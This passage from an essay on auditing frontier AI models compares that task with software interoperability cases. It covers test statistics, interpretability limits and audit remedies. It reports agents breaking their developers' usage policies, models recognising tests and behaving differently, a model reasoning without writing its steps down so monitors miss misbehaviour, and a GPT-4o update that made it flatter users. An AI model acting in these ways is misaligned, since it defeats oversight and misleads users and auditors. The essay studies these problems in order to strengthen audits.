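*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such problems systematically, using more than 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve leading models to choose between competing values. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. Many of the scenarios exposed principles that contradicted each other or were too vague to show which answer was better. The Samba team compared two servers in a similar way, but it could treat Microsoft's server as the correct one,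 whereas no model can be treated as correct.

Models that act as agents can depart much further from what their developers allow. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested 16 models on tasks involving conduct that their developers' usage policies prohibited. It found that every model did something its own developer forbids, at rates from 2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3. Usage policies are mainly rules for customers, so these results are weaker evidence of a gap between a model and its developer's intentions. They do show that an auditor can't infer how a model behaves from what its developer prohibits.

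### What 10,000 clean tests can show

No one can derive a model's behaviour from a document, so auditors depend heavily on tests. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 tests at random from the situations in which people will use the model, would recognise any failure, and finds that the model passes every test. How often might the model still fail?

If the true failure rate is *p*, the model has a chance of 1 − *p* of passing one test and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent tests. For 10,000 tests, this gives:

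| True failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 37% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 200 | 14% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |

Researchers often use 5% as the cut-off. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but the tests are also compatible with 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

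A company could tolerate 300 failures if they were clumsy answers, but not if they were attempts to break into another company's servers.

The example also unrealistically assumes that the auditor notices every failure. An auditor who noticed only half of them would have to double the limit, to 6 in 10,000. In addition, people who want to misuse a model don't choose their prompts at random. They search for one that works, then reuse and share it, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary use may become common.

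Evaluation awareness undermines even this modest limit. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the 10,000 tests. Only the other 1,000 then provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 3,000 failures in a million, assuming those tests are otherwise typical. If the model recognises every test, 10,000 passes are compatible with any failure rate. The auditor won't know how many tests the model recognised, so can't simply correct the calculation.

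*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked its belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These figures don't show that the belief made the models behave better, and the article's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's direction or size. An auditor needs that information to judge how far to trust a clean result.

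More realistic tests reduce the problem. In Anthropic's experiments on ten models, the models recognised fewer tests after researchers rewrote implausible scenarios and used a classifier to improve realism. But an auditor can't rule out that the tests a model still recognises are important.

### Was ordinary software any better documented?

The difference between software and models is easy to exaggerate. Microsoft struggled to describe its own protocols, and nobody has a complete description of Windows, just as nobody has one of a frontier model. Rivals still managed to make their products work with Windows.

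They managed because they could work on one part at a time. When Microsoft corrected its description of how a server locks files, its description of how the server checks passwords remained as accurate as before.

Askell and colleagues write that teaching Claude even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when that isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn from this rule that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act on that in unrelated conversations. Such training could therefore make an accurate description of the model wrong about behaviours that nobody meant to change.

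Changes to large programs have unexpected side effects too, so the difference is one of degree. But a programmer can usually trace a side effect to particular lines of code and correct them. A developer who tries to train a fault out of a model has to retest it to find out whether the fault is gone and what else has changed.

### Checking a claim without rebuilding the product

An auditor doesn't have to build a second Claude, and can check many of a company's claims without a complete description of the model. How much an incomplete description matters depends on the claim.

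Some of a company's claims are about the company itself, for example that its monitoring covers every agent or that it ran a certain test before releasing a model. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls evidence about how a developer works "process evidence" and evidence about what its models do "behavioural evidence". An auditor can collect process evidence from records and interviews, much as an accountant would. An auditor can also check a claim that a model has a certain ability, because one clear demonstration is enough.

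Claims that a model will never do something are much harder to verify. The auditor can test a sample of situations and calculate an upper limit on how often the behavior occurs, such as 3 in 10,000, or try to understand the model well enough to predict its behavior in the rest. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI includes both easier and harder claims. A thorough search of the records could in principle settle whether models have attempted to subvert their developers while OpenAI used them internally, because that question is about the past. Whether strong tests could provoke a model into subversion is harder to settle, because the number of possible tests is unlimited. Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that the kind of access an auditor needs also varies from claim to claim.

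This objection therefore holds for much of an auditor's work, including examining much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor didn't need a theory of OpenAI's models to ask what staff had done about the June alert. But it fails for the assurance the public probably wants most, which is that a model contains no dangerous surprises.

Companies could make audits easier by publishing claims that others can check, such as "our model produced no working malware in 10,000 tests of this kind", rather than "our model is safe". Model specifications help despite their gaps. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users more. Flattery already went against OpenAI's Model Spec, so the company could not plausibly have defended the change as a design choice.

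### Reverse engineering the weights

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and some hope to provide the missing description. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the most ambitious part of the field, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). The review also calls this reverse engineering. If researchers achieved it for a frontier model, the main difference between models and file formats would disappear.

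They are a long way from doing so. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of a frontier model's behaviour that current methods explain. The nearest figure comes from 2025, when Anthropic's researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to answer individual prompts. They reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They had also chosen the prompts themselves, so the figure doesn't mean they could explain a quarter of what the model does.

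When Accolade's engineers disassembled a Sega game, they got a list of instructions, each with a fixed meaning. A model's weights contain no such list. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, the individual units of its network, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Tools such as sparse autoencoders can partly separate the concepts, but the connections between the separated concepts are misleading.

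*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) investigates connections that are irrelevant to a model's behaviour or make it worse. These probably arise because the model has to fit so many concepts into a limited space. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that many connections went unused across millions of tokens, because the two concepts they joined were never active together. Someone reading the weights could see a strong connection and infer a rule that the model never applies. Nobody had yet identified specific examples in a trained model and measured their effects, so the paper studies a single-layer model, which is vastly smaller than frontier models.

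Two leading research teams have moved away from full reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced the change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader said it would work on testable tasks related to safety problems in current models.

Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's long-term aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It changed focus partly out of urgency. Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models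 at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who only read a model's text will miss more.

These decisions suggest that auditors shouldn't plan on having a complete description of a frontier model within the next few years. They don't show that full reverse engineering is impossible, and Anthropic's researchers are still working on the underlying science.

Partial reverse engineering can still be useful. Accolade ignored most of the code in Sega's games, and an auditor who wants to know whether a model recognised a test can ignore most of the model's weights. But Accolade knew which part it needed and could confirm that it had found it by running a game. An auditor searching for an unknown fault doesn't know where to look and has no comparable way to confirm that the search is complete.

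### Remedies that auditors could borrow

Several arrangements from the software cases could help auditors even without a complete description of a model. Apollo has already proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as internal ones, and Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when a system changes. The comparisons with software below, and the ways of adapting the other remedies, are inferences from the earlier cases, not established practice in AI auditing.

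When Microsoft said its documents were complete, the European trustee could check and give the Commission an informed opinion. OpenAI and Apollo had nobody to do this when they disagreed in December 2026 about how much access Apollo had received. A neutral technical referee with access to both the contract and OpenAI's systems could have decided whether Apollo could assess its four claims with the access it had.

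The referee would need powers, granted by statute or by the contract, that the European trustee lacked. Even with those powers, a referee could fail for lack of a standard. The trustee could ask whether a competent programmer could build a server from the documents. "Appropriate access" to a model is much vaguer, so a referee might end up approving whatever companies usually provide. A company might also shop for a lenient referee. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies doing this with auditors, and the same terms could apply to referees.

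The Technical Committee tested Microsoft's documents by having engineers build software from them. Auditors could also test a company's records for completeness, by sampling alerts, test results or training runs and checking whether the records include them, much as the METR and Redwood investigators sampled messages to check OpenAI's transcripts. The test fails if the company controls both sources and has removed the same items from each, or if the important events left no record.

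Nobody can rebuild a model's behaviour from its documentation, but people can use the documentation to predict that behaviour. An auditor could give testers the model specification and the company's safety report, ask them to predict how the model will respond to new prompts, and then run the prompts. If the predictions were often wrong, the documents would be missing something important. Guo and Wolfe do something related when they check whether models interpret the Spec as OpenAI intended without extra guidance. A good score would be less informative than a bad one, because testers could predict thousands of ordinary answers correctly and still know nothing about a rare failure.

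Apollo's proposal would give evaluators the same access as a company's internal teams, similar to the equal treatment that the Digital Markets Act gives Apple's rivals. Auditors would automatically get new methods when the company's own staff did, so their access would keep up with the technology. The company would also find it hard to claim that such access is impossible.

Apple stopped sharing Wi-Fi networks automatically with its own watches in the EU, which satisfied an equality rule without giving outsiders anything. An AI developer could likewise examine its models' internal activity less, or not at all, to reduce what it had to share with auditors. That would weaken the audits and make the models more dangerous. The fixed minimum level of access that Apollo also wants would reduce this incentive. Equal access also does little for an auditor who has six weeks if the company's own team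 has had a year.

**Notice of changes.** Under its agreement with Samba's developers, Microsoft had to update its documents soon after changing a protocol. A similar rule could require an AI developer to tell an auditor when it retrains a model, rewrites its hidden instructions or adjusts its safety filters. Brundage and colleagues would attach explicit conditions to each audit finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer held. For example, a finding might apply only to one version of the weights with a particular filter switched on.

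The company would probably decide which changes were important enough to report, and it might leave some out, as Microsoft did when it sometimes removed protocols from its documents without telling anyone. Auditors could make such omissions riskier for the company by regularly comparing the API's answers with saved ones. But a company that reported every small change could make the important ones hard to find. Customers can also change how they use a model. If they start using it to control industrial equipment, an audit of its performance as a chatbot becomes less relevant, even though nobody has altered the model.

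**A clean-room firewall.** An audit firm could divide its staff much as Compaq divided its programmers:

1. One group examines the model, the internal records and any trade secrets, and writes down its conclusions with the reasons for them.
2. A reviewer who works for neither the company nor the audit firm removes details that a competitor could use. The reviewer keeps a record of each removal and may not remove a conclusion because it is unfavourable.
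3. A second group, which has seen only the reviewed text, writes and publishes the report.

The publishing group couldn't leak a secret it had never seen, so the company would have less reason to demand control over the report. Both sides could also consult a written record if they later disagreed about what happened.

Separating the group that examines the evidence from the group that publishes the conclusions would help more in a dispute over trade secrets than in one over judgement. A programmer could check a BIOS description by building from it, but the publishing group could not check the conclusions it received. If the first group misread ambiguous evidence, the second would repeat the mistake. When evidence is as hard to interpret as that in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, a second evaluator would be more useful than a firewall between the groups.

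A firewall also needs more people than many audits have. The Hugging Face investigation had three investigators, and dividing them would have left too few to read the transcripts. The arrangement also depends on who appoints the reviewer, because a developer that did so could regain through the reviewer most of the control it had given up.
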